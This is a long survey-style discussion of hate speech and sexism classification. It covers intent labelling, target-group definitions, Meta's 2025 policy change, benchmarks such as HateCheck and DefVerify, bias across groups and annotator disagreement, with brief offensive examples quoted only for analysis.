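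Some of these models are now well behind the best available, and results on the same memes have improved. In 2026, Fasulo and colleagues came fourth at predicting how annotators were divided over intention. They scored 0.43, while the 2025 winner scored 0.33. The 2025 contest had only five entries, so the earlier score was not hard to beat.

Their program first estimates the probability that a meme is sexist, and then the probability that it is judgemental if it is sexist. If these are 0.7 and 0.4, the program assigns 0.28 to "judgemental" (0.7 × 0.4), 0.42 to "direct" and 0.30 to "not sexist". When it had to give a single answer, it chose "not sexist" for any meme whose first probability was below 0.5, even if the meme seemed clearly to condemn something. It ranked only twelfth on this version of the task, with a score of 0.50, though the team had not tuned it for single answers.

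Munisamy and colleagues classified memes using only the words printed on them. On their own validation data, their program reached an F1 of 0.58 for "not sexist", 0.42 for "direct" and 0.071 for "judgemental". It labelled 43 memes as judgemental, but judging by the F1 and the share of such memes in the data, only about four of those labels can have been right. Only 446 of the 3,149 training memes with a usable gold label were judgemental. Another 835 training memes had no gold label because the annotators were too divided.

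One meme the program misclassified describes a family meal at which the father gets the biggest fish and the mother the smallest. Four of the six annotators saw it as a criticism of sexism, one saw it as direct sexism and one did not find it sexist. The program labelled it "not sexist", which is understandable because the text only describes how a family shares fish. Another meme says "I crave a relationship with traditional gender roles." Four annotators called it direct sexism, one called it "judgemental" and one "not sexist". The image may have made the intent clear to some of them, but Munisamy and colleagues did not test a version of their program that used images.

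### Adding the speaker and the situation

In *COBRA Frames*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2023) studied what readers gain from knowing who is speaking, to whom and in what situation. They used the language model GPT-3.5 to write plausible contexts for statements marked as offensive in an earlier dataset. The model then explained each statement in its context, including the speaker's intent, the implied prejudice and the likely reaction of the people it was about. The resulting collection has 32,582 combinations of statement, context and explanation. Human checkers reviewed a sample of 567, and a majority found 97% of the explanations likely.

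For a harder test, Zhou and colleagues collected remarks from a website where people report microaggressions and had GPT-3.5 write one harmless and one offensive context for each. For example, "That's a good girl" is harmless when a parent says it to praise a daughter but offensive when a male boss says it to a female employee. They kept the 172 remarks for which all three annotators agreed on the effect of both contexts, giving 344 cases to classify.

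| Program | Accuracy | Harmless cases wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Calls everything offensive | 50.0% | All |
| GPT-3.5, with context | 55.2% | About 9 in 10 |
| Trained model, without context | 50.0% | About 7 in 10 |
| Same trained model, with context | 66.5% | About 2 in 3 |
| Larger trained model, with context | 71.4% | Just over half |

The model without context scored 50% because of how the test was designed. Each remark appears once as harmless and once as offensive, so a program that receives only the words gives the same answer both times and is right once. A better language model couldn't raise that score without the context. The more informative results come from the models given the context, which scored above 50% but still flagged most of the harmless cases. Supplying context therefore doesn't guarantee that a program will use it well.

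Zhou and colleagues selected remarks whose meaning changes with context, so their test can't show how often context matters in ordinary posts. GPT-3.5 also wrote the contexts, and a label such as "male boss" may be a much clearer hint than a moderator would find in a real conversation.

The experiment also measured offensiveness rather than intent, and a remark can offend without being meant to. Zhou and colleagues discuss a white speaker who tells a colleague who is not white, "I'm impressed that your English is so good!" The speaker probably means it as a compliment, but the remark can still insult the colleague by implying that people who are not white are not native speakers. An English teacher who praises a student in the same way also intends a compliment, but without the insult. Knowing the situation changes the judgement of the remark's effect but barely changes the judgement of the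 speaker's aim.

People can disagree about intent even when the situation is specified. In one of the generated examples, a white student in a class on Asian culture makes a crude sexual generalisation about Asian mothers to a professor. GPT-3.5 gave the student's intent as making a joke. Only one of three human checkers found that likely, and the suggested correction was that the student meant to insult Asian women, though the student could have intended both.

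Annotators usually can't supply missing information about the speaker. Sap and colleagues asked annotators whether the writer of a post might belong to the group it targeted, which matters for reclaimed slurs and self-deprecating jokes. Annotators gave the same answer 94% of the time, but mainly because only 4.6% of answers were "yes". Alpha, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.17.

There is less evidence on the effect of adding real context. The team that came first in 2025 at predicting how annotators were divided on the intention behind tweets had given its program relevant context for each tweet. It scored 0.46, ahead of 0.44 for the next team. This is consistent with a benefit from context, but the two programs also differed in other ways. A fair test would run the same program with and without the context.

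### Courts and moderators also infer intent

One reply to these doubts is that annotators should be able to infer intent from evidence, as courts and moderators do. Nobody can observe another person's intentions directly, yet courts convict people of crimes that require intent, and moderators decide whether someone is threatening a neighbour or quoting a film.

The reply is right that intent can be known, and the post about the uncle shows that two sentences can be enough. But a court usually has much more than the words. It can hear and question the author's explanation, read earlier messages, and consider whether the author knew the people concerned or took steps to carry out a threat. Moderators have less evidence, but they may be able to see the conversation, the account's other posts and any previous warnings, whereas an annotator given a single post has none of this context.

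Suppose a post reads only "My uncle says women are too stupid to vote." It is a complaint if it answers the question "Why don't you visit him any more?", but more likely an endorsement if its author has spent the week arguing that women should lose the vote. Neither more careful annotators nor a better language model could determine the author's intent from the sentence alone.

Courts also use a different standard of certainty. In many legal systems, a criminal court must acquit if it has reasonable doubt about a required intention. In EXIST, an intention can become a meme's official label if three of six annotators choose it. That may be acceptable for training a program, but it is weak evidence of what a particular person meant.

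A purpose-based definition of hate speech is easier to apply in a courtroom than in a dataset of isolated posts. Annotators who see only a single post can label whether it seems deliberate, but they judge this largely from the wording, much as they judge offensiveness. To label actual intent, researchers could store the conversation and some of the author's earlier posts, or ask authors what they meant, although people accused of hate speech have a reason to say they were joking. Researchers would also have to collect and protect far more personal information.

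## How the choice of target groups changes the task

Readers can often tell whom a post attacks even when they can't tell what its author meant. But two annotators who agree on the target and the meaning can still label the post differently if they are working on different datasets, only one of which covers the group under attack.

### Which groups count

Khurana and colleagues proposed criteria for defining hate speech and compared the definitions behind 20 English datasets. Eighteen of the definitions name the groups or characteristics they cover. Sixteen of these include gender or women, but only two list age. One of the two definitions without gender is about Islamophobia, and the other follows EU law on incitement to hatred.

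Fifteen of the definitions don't specify whether a dominant group can be a target. Four cover only non-dominant groups, and one (for a dataset called HateXplain) includes white people. The table shows how much this matters for a dataset that covers religion and gender, if men are considered a dominant group and Muslims are not. The first post is Khurana and colleagues' example, and the last two are invented.

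| Post | Dominant groups count | Dominant groups never count | Dominant groups count only if the post calls for violence |
|---|---|---|---|
| "They should lock you up!" | Not hate speech | Not hate speech | Not hate speech |
| The same words with a slur for Muslims | Hate speech | Hate speech | Hate speech |
| "Men are trash." | Hate speech | Not hate speech | Not hate speech |
| "Someone should shoot every man in this office." | Hate speech | Not hate speech | Hate speech |

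The first two posts differ only in the slur, which links the threat to a group. If this link were not required, any insult to a Muslim could count as hate speech, and annotators would need to know who received it. But requiring the link means that a dataset will miss posts by people who choose their victims by religion but never mention it. Khurana and colleagues accept evidence from elsewhere in the conversation if annotators can see it.

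The main argument for leaving out dominant groups is that abuse can do more harm to people with less power. But Khurana and colleagues note that some laws, including Dutch law, do not make this distinction. Dominance also varies by country. Christians are a dominant group in some countries and a persecuted minority in others, so a dataset that excludes attacks on them may suit one country but not another.

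These choices also affect whether one task contains another. "Men are trash" is gender bias if the definition covers every gender, and it is hate speech in a dataset that covers men. But it is not sexism under Kirk and colleagues' definition, which is limited to abuse of women. A hate speech dataset can therefore include hate speech about gender that a sexism dataset excludes, only because the two cover different groups.

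Narrowing a rule after annotation takes much less work than widening it. A researcher who decides to exclude attacks on men needs to reread only the posts labelled as hate speech, or none at all if the dataset records each post's target. To include attacks on men, the researcher must reread the posts labelled as harmless or merely offensive. In the Davidson dataset, that would mean rereading about 23,400 tweets instead of 1,400.

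### Groups protected by law

OSCE's *Hate crime legislation in Belgium* reproduces an article of the Belgian criminal code that makes a discriminatory motive an aggravating factor in other crimes. The article's long list of protected characteristics includes sex, gender identity, breastfeeding, language and trade union membership. The article doesn't define hate speech, but a system designed around its list would have to cover a call to attack French speakers. Annotators working from the Dutch list, which omits language, could have labelled the same call "not hate speech". Anyone using their negative labels in Belgium would need to check them first.

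A law can also protect groups to different degrees. According to Khurana and colleagues, who consulted the Dutch criminal code in 2022, inciting hatred or violence against people because of their gender could be an offence. Insulting a group was an offence if the insult was based on race or religion, but not if it was based on gender. A dataset that followed those rules could not use one definition of "insult" for every group.

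EU law on incitement has recently expanded to cover gender, which the 2008 Framework Decision left out. Article 8 of *Directive (EU) 2024/1385* (2024), which deals with violence against women and domestic violence, adds an offence of "cyber incitement to violence or hatred". CDT, a digital rights organisation that wanted the offence defined more clearly, describes the draft version as covering incitement on the basis of gender. According to the Council of Europe's short summary, also titled *Directive (EU) 2024/1385*, the directive applies to victims of any gender, but this does not settle whether inciting hatred of men would be an offence.

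An online call to beat women would have been outside the scope of a dataset based on the Framework Decision, but it could now be criminal incitement. The dataset's positive labels would remain valid, but annotators would need to search the negatives for gender-based incitement. Most sexist posts would keep their negative labels because a stereotype or an insult is not necessarily incitement.

### Meta's rewrite of January 2025

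On 7 January 2025, Meta replaced the hate speech rules for Facebook, Instagram and Threads with a policy on "hateful conduct". The list of protected characteristics still includes sex, gender identity and sexual orientation, but Meta changed which remarks it prohibits. The table draws on the change log in Meta's *Hateful conduct* and the comparison in Schneider's *Meta removes many hate speech protections* (2025).

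| Remark | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Describing women as household objects or property | Prohibited | Meta deleted the prohibition |
| Calling transgender people "it" | Prohibited | Meta deleted the prohibition |
| Calling people mentally ill because they are gay or transgender | Prohibited | Allowed |
| Arguing that women should not serve in the police | Prohibited | Allowed |
| Calling women stupid | Prohibited | Prohibited |

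Axios' *Meta's new policies open gate to hate* (2025) points out that exceptions in Meta's rules let people target women, gay and transgender people, and immigrants in ways that the company forbids for other groups. For example, the rules allow a user to argue that women should not be teachers but still prohibit the same argument about Muslims.

Meta also deleted "I hate" and "I can't stand" from its list of prohibited expressions, a change that affects every group. Meta still says in the policy's introduction that it removes "expressions of contempt or disgust", so it isn't clear how moderators should treat "I hate women".

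A classifier trained on labels made under Meta's old rules would flag posts that Meta now allows. A researcher could not correct those labels by removing everything about gender, because Meta still prohibits calling women stupid. Unless the dataset recorded what each post says about the group as well as which group it targets, people would have to reread the posts to correct the labels.

### HateCheck

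To compare how well a classifier detects hate speech against different groups, researchers need similar sentences about each group. HateCheck, which Paul Röttger and colleagues published in 2021, provides 3,728 short English test cases for this purpose, each checked by five annotators. Many come from templates such as "[IDENTITY] are disgusting", filled in for seven groups: women, trans people, gay people, Black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants.

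The cases cover 29 kinds of content, which Röttger and colleagues chose after interviewing staff at non-governmental organisations. Some kinds are hateful, such as threats and dehumanising remarks. Others only look hateful, such as reclaimed slurs and posts that quote hate speech to condemn it. *Classification is a RAG problem* (2025) counts 2,563 hateful cases and 1,165 non-hateful ones. Because the split is so uneven, results for each kind of content and each group are more useful than overall accuracy.

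HateCheck's sentences are simpler than much real hate speech, so failing on them is more informative than passing. A high score can also result from training on the test cases. *HateBench* (2025) reports that a commercial detector called Moderation reached an F1 of 0.999 on HateCheck, and suggests that its developers may have done this.

### DefVerify: do classifiers follow their datasets' definitions?

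In *DEFVERIFY*, Khurana, Nalisnick and Fokkens (2024) used HateCheck to test whether classifiers learn the definition that comes with their training data. They recorded what the definitions of six datasets include, exclude or leave open, then trained two language models, fBERT and RoBERTa, on each dataset, repeating the training five times. They tested the models on HateCheck, to which they had added hostile remarks about men and white people. Because the test sentences are simple, the researchers expected at least 80% accuracy on anything a definition clearly covers.

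Most of the models did not perform well enough. The table shows results for the four datasets whose definitions specify whether men and white people can be targets. One of them, the Measuring Hate Speech Corpus, contains about 40,000 comments.

| Training dataset | Do men and white people count? | Result for men and white people | Result for other groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waseem-Hovy | No | Correctly ignored | Poor on gender and nationality; most racism classed as sexism |
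| Dynamically Generated Dataset | No | Attacks on white people wrongly flagged | Good |
| Measuring Hate Speech Corpus | Yes | Many attacks missed | Many attacks missed |
| HateXplain | Yes | Many attacks missed | Many attacks missed |

The models trained on Waseem-Hovy followed the rule on dominant groups, but this is weak evidence that they had learned it. They also missed much of the hostility to women, so they may have failed to flag remarks about men for the same reason.

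HateXplain's poor results partly reflect its separate label for offensive posts. When Khurana and colleagues removed those posts from the training data, accuracy improved for the target groups, including the dominant ones. Models trained on the Founta dataset detected hatred based on gender, sexual orientation and religion, but also flagged many harmless sentences.

Khurana and colleagues then searched the training data for possible causes:

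- **Waseem-Hovy:** Only 0.8% of the training tweets mention "trans", and only two of those have the label "sexist". The word "black" appears in 64 tweets, of which 11 are labelled racist. Several sexist tweets contain phrases such as "I'm not sexist", which HateCheck's sentences would not usually include.
- **Dynamically Generated Dataset:** Of the training posts that mention "white", 746 are labelled hateful and 394 are not. Many of them claim that white people are superior, so a model could learn to associate the word with hate without learning who is under attack.
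- **Measuring Hate Speech Corpus:** Of 528 comments that mention "men", 120 are labelled hateful. One comment calling men trash is labelled hateful, while two others that do so are not.

The inconsistent labels could plausibly explain the missed attacks on men, but the count of 120 is less persuasive. That is 23% of the comments that mention men, close to the 26% of all comments in the corpus that are labelled hateful. Keyword counts also cannot show what a model learned. Khurana and colleagues call their search a first step and suggest tracing which training examples influenced particular mistakes.

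### Groups named, labelled and found in the data

*The Unseen Targets of Hate* (Yu, Sen and colleagues, 2024) looks for similar gaps across the field. It reviews 341 papers published up to March 2022, which introduced 492 datasets of hate speech and related abuse. About 64% of the datasets specify at least one target. Race is the most common category (38% of all datasets), followed by gender (35%) and religion (32%), while age, disability and social class are much rarer. In Spanish and French datasets the most common category is gender, and in Arabic and Turkish ones it is religion.

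Yu and colleagues examined 15 widely used English datasets, comparing the targets mentioned in each dataset's definition with those its creators had taken steps to identify, for example by giving annotators a label for each group. These lists matched exactly in only three datasets. Seven definitions mentioned targets that the creators did not label, usually because annotators only had to decide whether a post was hateful. Two datasets labelled more targets than their definitions mentioned, and three neither mentioned nor labelled any. If a definition mentions religion but nobody labels it, users can't easily tell whether the dataset contains enough religious hatred for a model to learn from.

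Yu and colleagues also searched the hateful posts for words associated with eleven categories. In datasets with stated targets, one category that the datasets' creators had neither defined nor labelled could make up as much as 16% of the posts. Yu and colleagues warn that a classifier meant to detect hatred of women could instead learn to detect opposition to left-wing politics if the two often occur together in the training data.

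The 16% figure is a rough estimate. Yu and colleagues checked 33 posts by hand and found that the word search had assigned the correct category to only 21. The search also found no target in 35% of the hateful posts, and Yu and colleagues did not measure how many targets it missed. The comparison between definitions and labels is more reliable because three researchers read the papers and discussed their disagreements.

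### Does learning about one group help with another?

A general hate speech detector should recognise "They belong in a zoo" whichever group "they" refers to. Khurana and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Yoder and colleagues in which models generalised poorly from some target groups to others. The models trained on Waseem-Hovy, which covers sexism and racism, also did not flag attacks on gay and disabled people. This was correct under the dataset's definition, but it would be a failure in a general hate speech detector.

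A model can misclassify a new post because the target group is unfamiliar, because the insult is unfamiliar, or both. *Compositional Generalisation for Explainable Hate Speech Detection* (2025) introduces a benchmark that tests these cases separately. One test combines new groups with threats and insults from the training data, another combines familiar groups with new threats and insults, and a third makes both new. A low score on only the first test would suggest that the model's detection of hate depends on the particular groups in its training data.

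*Hate Speech Detection with Generalizable Target-aware Fairness* (Chen, Risius and colleagues, 2024) presents GetFair, a system meant to make a classifier rely more on how a post talks about people than on who they are. GetFair turns the post into a list of numbers and passes it through a filter meant to remove information about the group. A second program is trained to predict the group from the filtered numbers, while the filter is trained to make those predictions fail. GetFair creates each filter from numbers that represent the group's name, so it can make one for a group absent from the training data. On two datasets in which every test post mentioned at least one new group, it achieved a better balance between accuracy and equal treatment than the methods it was compared with.

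Removing all information about the group would be a mistake if the rules depend on the group. A classifier must distinguish men from women to follow the Waseem-Hovy definition, and women from Muslims to apply Meta's rule on teaching jobs.

Large language models can also take their list of groups from an instruction. Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, tested four such models on HateCheck sentences. When HateCheck's own definition was added to the instructions, one of the models, Hy4 Preview, missed 13 attacks on immigrants that it had recognised without the definition. Its explanation was that the definition did not list immigrants. This was true, although immigrants are one of HateCheck's seven groups.

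### False alarms from group words

A classifier may also learn to treat a group's name as a sign of hate. In 2018, Park and colleagues found that a classifier labelled "You are a good woman" as sexist. *Gender bias detection on hate speech classification* (Nascimento, Cavalcanti and Costa-Abreu, 2024) gives a similar example from an earlier model, which scored a harmless sentence at 0.13 for hate when it contained "man" and 0.40 when it contained "woman". If "woman" appears mostly in hateful training posts, a model can reduce its training errors by treating the word as evidence of hate.

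In *Disentangling Hate Across Target Identities*, Jin, Wanner and Koya (2024) tested hate speech classifiers on 333 HateCheck templates, changing only the group named in each, and then on more natural sentences written by GPT-3.5. On the templates, all the classifiers gave higher scores on average to sentences about gay people, Black people and Muslims, and lower scores to sentences about women and disabled people.

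| Classifier | Women: precision | Women: recall | Black people: precision | Black people: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HateBERT | 0.77 | 0.59 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| ToxDect-roberta | 0.71 | 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.96 |
| Perspective | 0.98 | 0.62 | 0.84 | 0.97 |
| Llama Guard 3 (smaller) | 0.99 | 0.79 | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| Llama Guard 3 (larger) | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.98 |

The larger Llama Guard model flagged almost no harmless sentences about women, but it missed 17% of the hateful ones. It missed only 2% of the hateful sentences about Black people, but 12% of the sentences it flagged about them were harmless. The same classifier can therefore miss too much hate speech about one group while flagging too many harmless sentences about another.

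Detectors have continued to flag harmless texts about gay people as hateful. *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026) tested detectors on text written by language models. Among texts about gay people, Google's Perspective correctly flagged 87 as hateful and wrongly flagged 508, a precision of about 0.15. One of the wrongly flagged texts began "Gay people are awesome". The pattern did not appear in the original HateBench results, so it may depend partly on the newer texts.

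Wang and Song's results, from November 2026, suggest that large language models now make fewer errors of this kind. One model, GLM-5.3-Flash, wrongly flagged 10.4% of the harmless sentences about Black people, compared with at most 3.6% for any other group. But 8 of the 13 errors involved reclaimed slurs, which HateCheck includes for only some groups. On sentences that were identical for all seven groups except for the group named, the error rate for Black people was only 3.6 percentage points above the average for the others. Flagging reclaimed slurs still penalises people for how they talk among themselves, but the model is reacting to the slur rather than the group's name.

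All four models had a balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on hateful and harmless cases) above 0.95, but some missed hateful sentences about women more often than the same sentences about other groups. Hy4 Preview's error rate was 8.3 percentage points higher for women than the average for the other six groups, and DeepSeek Flash's was 4.4 points higher. Hy4 Preview labelled "I really can't stand women like you" as personal dislike of an individual, but labelled the same sentence about trans people as hate speech.

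A reader who sees "women like you" as a personal insult, as one reasonably could, should see "trans people like you" the same way. Giving the models a definition that lists sex as a protected characteristic reduced Hy4 Preview's gap only to 6.7 points, and the change was not statistically significant. Wang and Song tested only models from Chinese companies on artificial English sentences, so the gap may differ for other models and other text.

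### One general classifier or one for each group

These uneven error rates are a reason to build a separate classifier for each group. A misogyny classifier could learn the particular vocabulary of misogyny and follow gender-specific rules, such as Meta's. Its developers would also notice a recall of 0.62 for women, which they might miss if they looked only at a good overall score.

Training a separate classifier for each target group requires enough examples of each group, and many groups have few. Chen and colleagues add that new targets constantly appear online, so nobody could build a filter for each one in advance. Posts about several groups are also difficult, because a classifier for women and another for Muslims might each detect only part of an attack on Muslim women. False alarms also add up when many classifiers run together.

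A general classifier can learn from examples about every group. *PersonaHate* (2026) compares two ways of training a small language model to detect hatred of groups that detectors handle badly. One version uses about 2,000 artificial posts about a single group, and the other about 67,000 posts covering 34 groups. This comparison reflects the choice developers face, but it cannot separate the benefit of more groups from that of more posts. To do that, a researcher would also have to train a version on 2,000 posts spread across the 34 groups.

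Developers can correct some of the differences in a general classifier's errors between groups without building a new classifier. Jin and colleagues subtracted each group's average shift from that group's scores. This raised Perspective's recall for women from 0.62 to 0.78 and lowered its precision from 0.98 to 0.95. It had little effect on ToxDect-roberta and Llama Guard because their scores were mostly close to 0 or 1, so a small adjustment rarely changed the classification.

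For hate speech, a general classifier with separate test results for each group seems the better starting point. A specialised classifier is worth adding when those results show a gap between groups that adjusting the scores cannot close, or when different rules apply to a group. The case for a separate gender bias detector is stronger, because it must also find wording such as the generic "his".

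## Whose judgement becomes the label

Annotators using the same list of target groups can still label a post differently. Suppose three annotators read the post "Funny how the same little group owns every bank." One recognises an old antisemitic claim and labels the post hateful. The other two see a complaint about bankers and label it not hateful, which becomes the gold label by majority vote.

When three annotators split two to one over a post, some researchers would check which label the guidelines require and correct whoever got it wrong. Others would keep all three answers, because the split shows how people read the post. In *Subjective Isms?*, Cercas Curry, Abercrombie and Talat (2024) raise another possibility, that one annotator knows something the other two don't, in which case the majority is wrong.

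### Applying a rule or giving an opinion

In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) named two approaches to annotation. In prescriptive annotation, the guidelines set out one view and annotators apply it even if they disagree. In descriptive annotation, annotators give their own opinions, so the dataset works like a detailed survey.

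The main argument for prescriptive annotation is that a platform needs a program that applies its policy, not the opinions of whoever labelled the data. Khurana and colleagues add that a yes-or-no classifier needs consistently labelled examples, so most existing datasets should ideally be prescriptive. When annotators disagree under this approach, someone has misapplied the guidelines or the guidelines are unclear, and researchers can fix either problem. Written guidelines also let outsiders see the chosen view and object to it.

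However, no guidelines cover every post. Facebook's moderators were using about 300 pages of rules when a whistleblower shared them in 2021. Khurana and colleagues point out that experts disagree even when they apply criminal law.

Descriptive annotation keeps opinions that a majority vote would discard. It suits a researcher who wants to know who finds a post hateful, or a platform that wants to estimate how many users would object to a decision. But without a correct answer, an unusual opinion is hard to tell from a careless mistake. To work as a survey, descriptive annotation also needs many annotators per post, because three can't represent the public. Röttger and colleagues mention one study that collected ratings from 641 annotators, but for only 15 texts.

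Röttger and colleagues criticise datasets that follow neither approach, including the Davidson and Waseem-Hovy datasets, but they don't favour one approach over the other. The Waseem-Hovy annotators had 11 criteria, but one was whether a tweet used a "problematic" hashtag, which they could decide only by consulting their own opinions.

### Offence is personal, sexism is social

Cercas Curry and colleagues object to treating hate speech as a matter of individual opinion. They separate two judgements that annotation tasks often combine: whether a remark offends someone, which only that person knows, and whether it is sexist or racist, which depends on the norms and stereotypes of a particular society at a particular time. A sexist joke can amuse one woman and anger another, but it is equally sexist in both cases.

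Cercas Curry and colleagues argue that stereotypes are shared beliefs that groups form collectively and researchers can catalogue. People can know a stereotype without believing it, so an annotator can recognise one without being offended. They conclude that whether a statement is hate speech depends on the presence of a stereotype, not on whether individual readers find it offensive.

Cercas Curry and colleagues' claim about "norms" makes more sense if it refers to shared stereotypes rather than to what most people approve of. They acknowledge that some sexism is socially acceptable, such as the belief that women need protection, so majority approval can't determine the right label. A society shares that belief, and whether a remark draws on it has a right answer.

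If a stereotype is enough to make a post hate speech, the compliment about Anna's natural talent for nursing is hate speech. The rule would also need an exception for people who repeat a stereotype to reject it, as in the post about the uncle. And if hate speech must also contain a stereotype, "I can't stand Norwegians and I hope they all suffer" would not be hate speech, although it fits the United Nations definition that Cercas Curry and colleagues quote.

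Their argument about annotators doesn't depend on this broad definition. Someone who reserves "hate speech" for attacks can still accept that an annotator may miss one. The post about banks is an attack only if the "little group" means Jews, and an annotator who has never heard of the conspiracy theory won't know that.

Cercas Curry and colleagues draw on standpoint theory, which holds that people's social position affects what they can know. They cite a 2021 study by Larimore and colleagues in which white annotators were far worse than Black annotators at identifying anti-Black racism. They argue that even careful guidelines can't replace a lifetime of experience. They recommend recruiting people with relevant experience, letting annotators say when they lack it, and labelling offence separately from sexism or racism.

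Deciding which annotators are competent is difficult because researchers need correct answers to measure competence, and those answers usually come from annotators whose competence is in question. Cercas Curry and colleagues concede that researchers probably can't recruit the right people for every post, or even know which characteristics those people should have.

### Instructions and question layout

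Röttger and colleagues tested how much instructions affect agreement. They took 200 tweets from the Davidson dataset on which the three original annotators had split two to one. For half of the tweets, the majority label was hateful. Sixty UK crowdworkers, randomly divided into three groups of 20, then relabelled all 200. The table gives the average agreement between annotators and Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two people.

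| Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Say whether you personally feel the post is hateful | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Say whether it meets the criteria for hate speech (short definition) | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| Say whether it meets the criteria for hate speech (detailed guidelines) | 93.7% | 0.78 |

Annotators reached high agreement only with the detailed guidelines. People given the short definition agreed with each other no more than people giving personal opinions, and the tweets that caused disagreement within each group did not differ systematically. Annotators had already disagreed about every tweet once, so the detailed guidelines must have helped them resolve many hard cases.

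High agreement doesn't show that the labels are right. If annotators had to mark every tweet containing a slur as hateful, they would probably also reach a high kappa, but they would mislabel tweets that quote or reclaim slurs.

Ross, Rist and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring the Reliability of Hate Speech Annotations*, also found that a short definition did little to improve agreement between annotators. They showed 20 German tweets about the refugee crisis to 56 internet users. 25 of the users saw Twitter's rule on hateful conduct above every tweet, while the other 31 relied on their own understanding of hate speech. Alpha ranged from 0.18 to 0.29 across the two groups and three questions, and the definition did not consistently raise it. The researchers, who knew the published definitions, had reached only 0.38 on a larger collection of tweets.

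The definition did affect what people wanted Twitter to do. Those who saw it wanted to ban 33% of the tweets, compared with 18% for those who didn't. Their answers on whether a tweet was hate speech and whether it should be banned differed in only 18 of 500 cases. The definition was a list of things Twitter prohibits, so they may have inferred that anything matching it should be banned.

The layout of the questions can change the labels even when the definitions are identical. In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned 917 American crowdworkers to one of five layouts. Everyone read the same tutorial, and three annotators in each layout labelled each of the same 3,000 tweets from the Davidson dataset.

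| Layout | Answers marking hate speech | Answers marking offensive language |
|---|---|---|
| Both labels on one screen | 26.8% | 51.6% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 29.6% | 58.8% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 28.2% | 58.5% |
| Hate speech for the whole batch, then offensive language | 33.5% | 54.4% |
| Offensive language for the whole batch, then hate speech | 31.8% | 59.0% |

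The highest share of hate speech labels is a quarter larger than the lowest. Kern and colleagues suggest several explanations, which they can't distinguish between with their data. People who see both options at once may tick one and move on, or think too hard about the difference between them. People who go through the same batch twice may get tired.

The majority labels also differed between layouts, with an alpha of only 0.48 to 0.60 for hate speech. Layout doesn't account for all of this disagreement, because different people labelled the tweets for each layout, and two groups using the same layout would also have disagreed somewhat.

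Kern and colleagues trained classifiers on the labels from each layout. The classifiers' hate speech predictions agreed with each other more closely than the human labels did, with alphas of 0.75 to 0.84, but still differed. Classifiers scored no higher when they were tested on labels from the layout they were trained on. They probably would have if they had learned a distinct idea of hate speech from each layout.

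### Who the annotators are and what they know

*The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) reports that classifiers trained on widely used datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets offensive if they were in African American English, a dialect that many Black Americans speak. In an experiment, some annotators saw only the tweet, some were also told its dialect, and some were prompted to consider the author's likely race. Those told the dialect were significantly less likely to call tweets in African American English offensive. According to Röttger and colleagues, such prompts reduced the racial bias in the labels but may not have eliminated it.

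This result complicates the argument about competence, because the labels changed when annotators had more information, not different experience. Some mistakes that look like a lack of experience may therefore be easier to fix, by informing annotators rather than replacing them. But the experiment concerned offensiveness, and knowing a tweet's dialect would not help anyone recognise a coded claim about banks.

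Expertise in the subject may matter too. In a 2016 study, Talat, who also helped to create the Waseem-Hovy dataset, compared feminist activists (the experts) with crowdworkers (the amateurs). *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (Chance, Pattichis and colleagues, 2026) reports that the amateurs labelled more texts as hate speech than the experts did, even when both groups received training. The comparison shows that the two groups apply different standards, but the amateurs' extra labels are errors only if the experts are right.

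In *NLPositionality*, Santy, Liang and colleagues (2023) looked at annotators' backgrounds more broadly. They had 1,096 volunteers in 87 countries relabel 600 texts, half of them from the Dynamically Generated Dataset. For each demographic group, they averaged the volunteers' answers to each text and correlated the averages with the original labels.

Men and women matched the hate speech labels about equally well, with correlations of 0.65 and 0.63. The correlations differed more between native English speakers (0.70) and others (0.46), and among White (0.69), Black (0.56) and Latino (0.43) participants. Part of these larger gaps may be due to differences in the number of answers. White participants gave 1,831 answers and Latino participants 239, and averages of fewer answers are noisier, which lowers the correlation. Men and women gave similar numbers of answers, so that comparison is fairer.

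Gender may still make a difference. The hate speech texts covered many targets, so a disagreement about posts on women could disappear in the overall correlation. The other 300 texts described everyday actions, which volunteers rated as good, acceptable or bad. On average, women rated "Telling a woman what to do" as bad, whereas men rated it as acceptable. This is only one item, and the volunteers were judging behaviour, not biased text.

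Users of existing datasets often can't check whether annotators' backgrounds affected the labels. Wang and colleagues found that 78 of the 135 datasets in their survey reported nothing about the annotators' demographics. Only 33 reported gender, and three reported political leanings.

### Reclaimed slurs

If experience makes people competent, members of a community should be good judges of slurs against it. Chance and colleagues tested whether they agree with one another. They recruited 21 people through organisations for Black, queer and female AI researchers, and chose 100 texts for each of three slurs, one each against Black people, gay people and women. Members of the targeted community labelled each set, judging whether the slur was derogatory and whether a moderation system should report the text if its author belonged to the community and if not.

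| Slur against | Derogatory? | Report if the author is a member? | Report if the author is not a member? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black people | 0.19 | 0.17 | −0.06 |
| Gay people | 0.27 | 0.17 | 0.24 |
| Women | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.25 |

All of these alphas are low. A rare answer can pull alpha down, but that is unlikely to explain all nine values.

Some of the disagreement came from missing context. One tweet used the slur for women and said they badly wanted "a lemonade moment". One annotator took this as a reference to Beyoncé, who released the album *Lemonade*, and another thought it was nonsense. Interviews with seven of the annotators suggested that personal history also mattered, including how they had encountered the word in their families and communities.

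The study weakens the idea that any member of a community can supply the correct label, but it doesn't refute Cercas Curry and colleagues. They would separate whether a post is hateful from whether a platform should allow it, and two of the questions in the table are about what a moderation system should do. Agreement was highest on whether the slur was derogatory, as they would expect, though 0.33 is still poor. Each slur had only six to nine annotators, and Chance and colleagues gave them no training. Detailed guidelines might have produced more agreement while imposing one view of reclamation on people with differing views.

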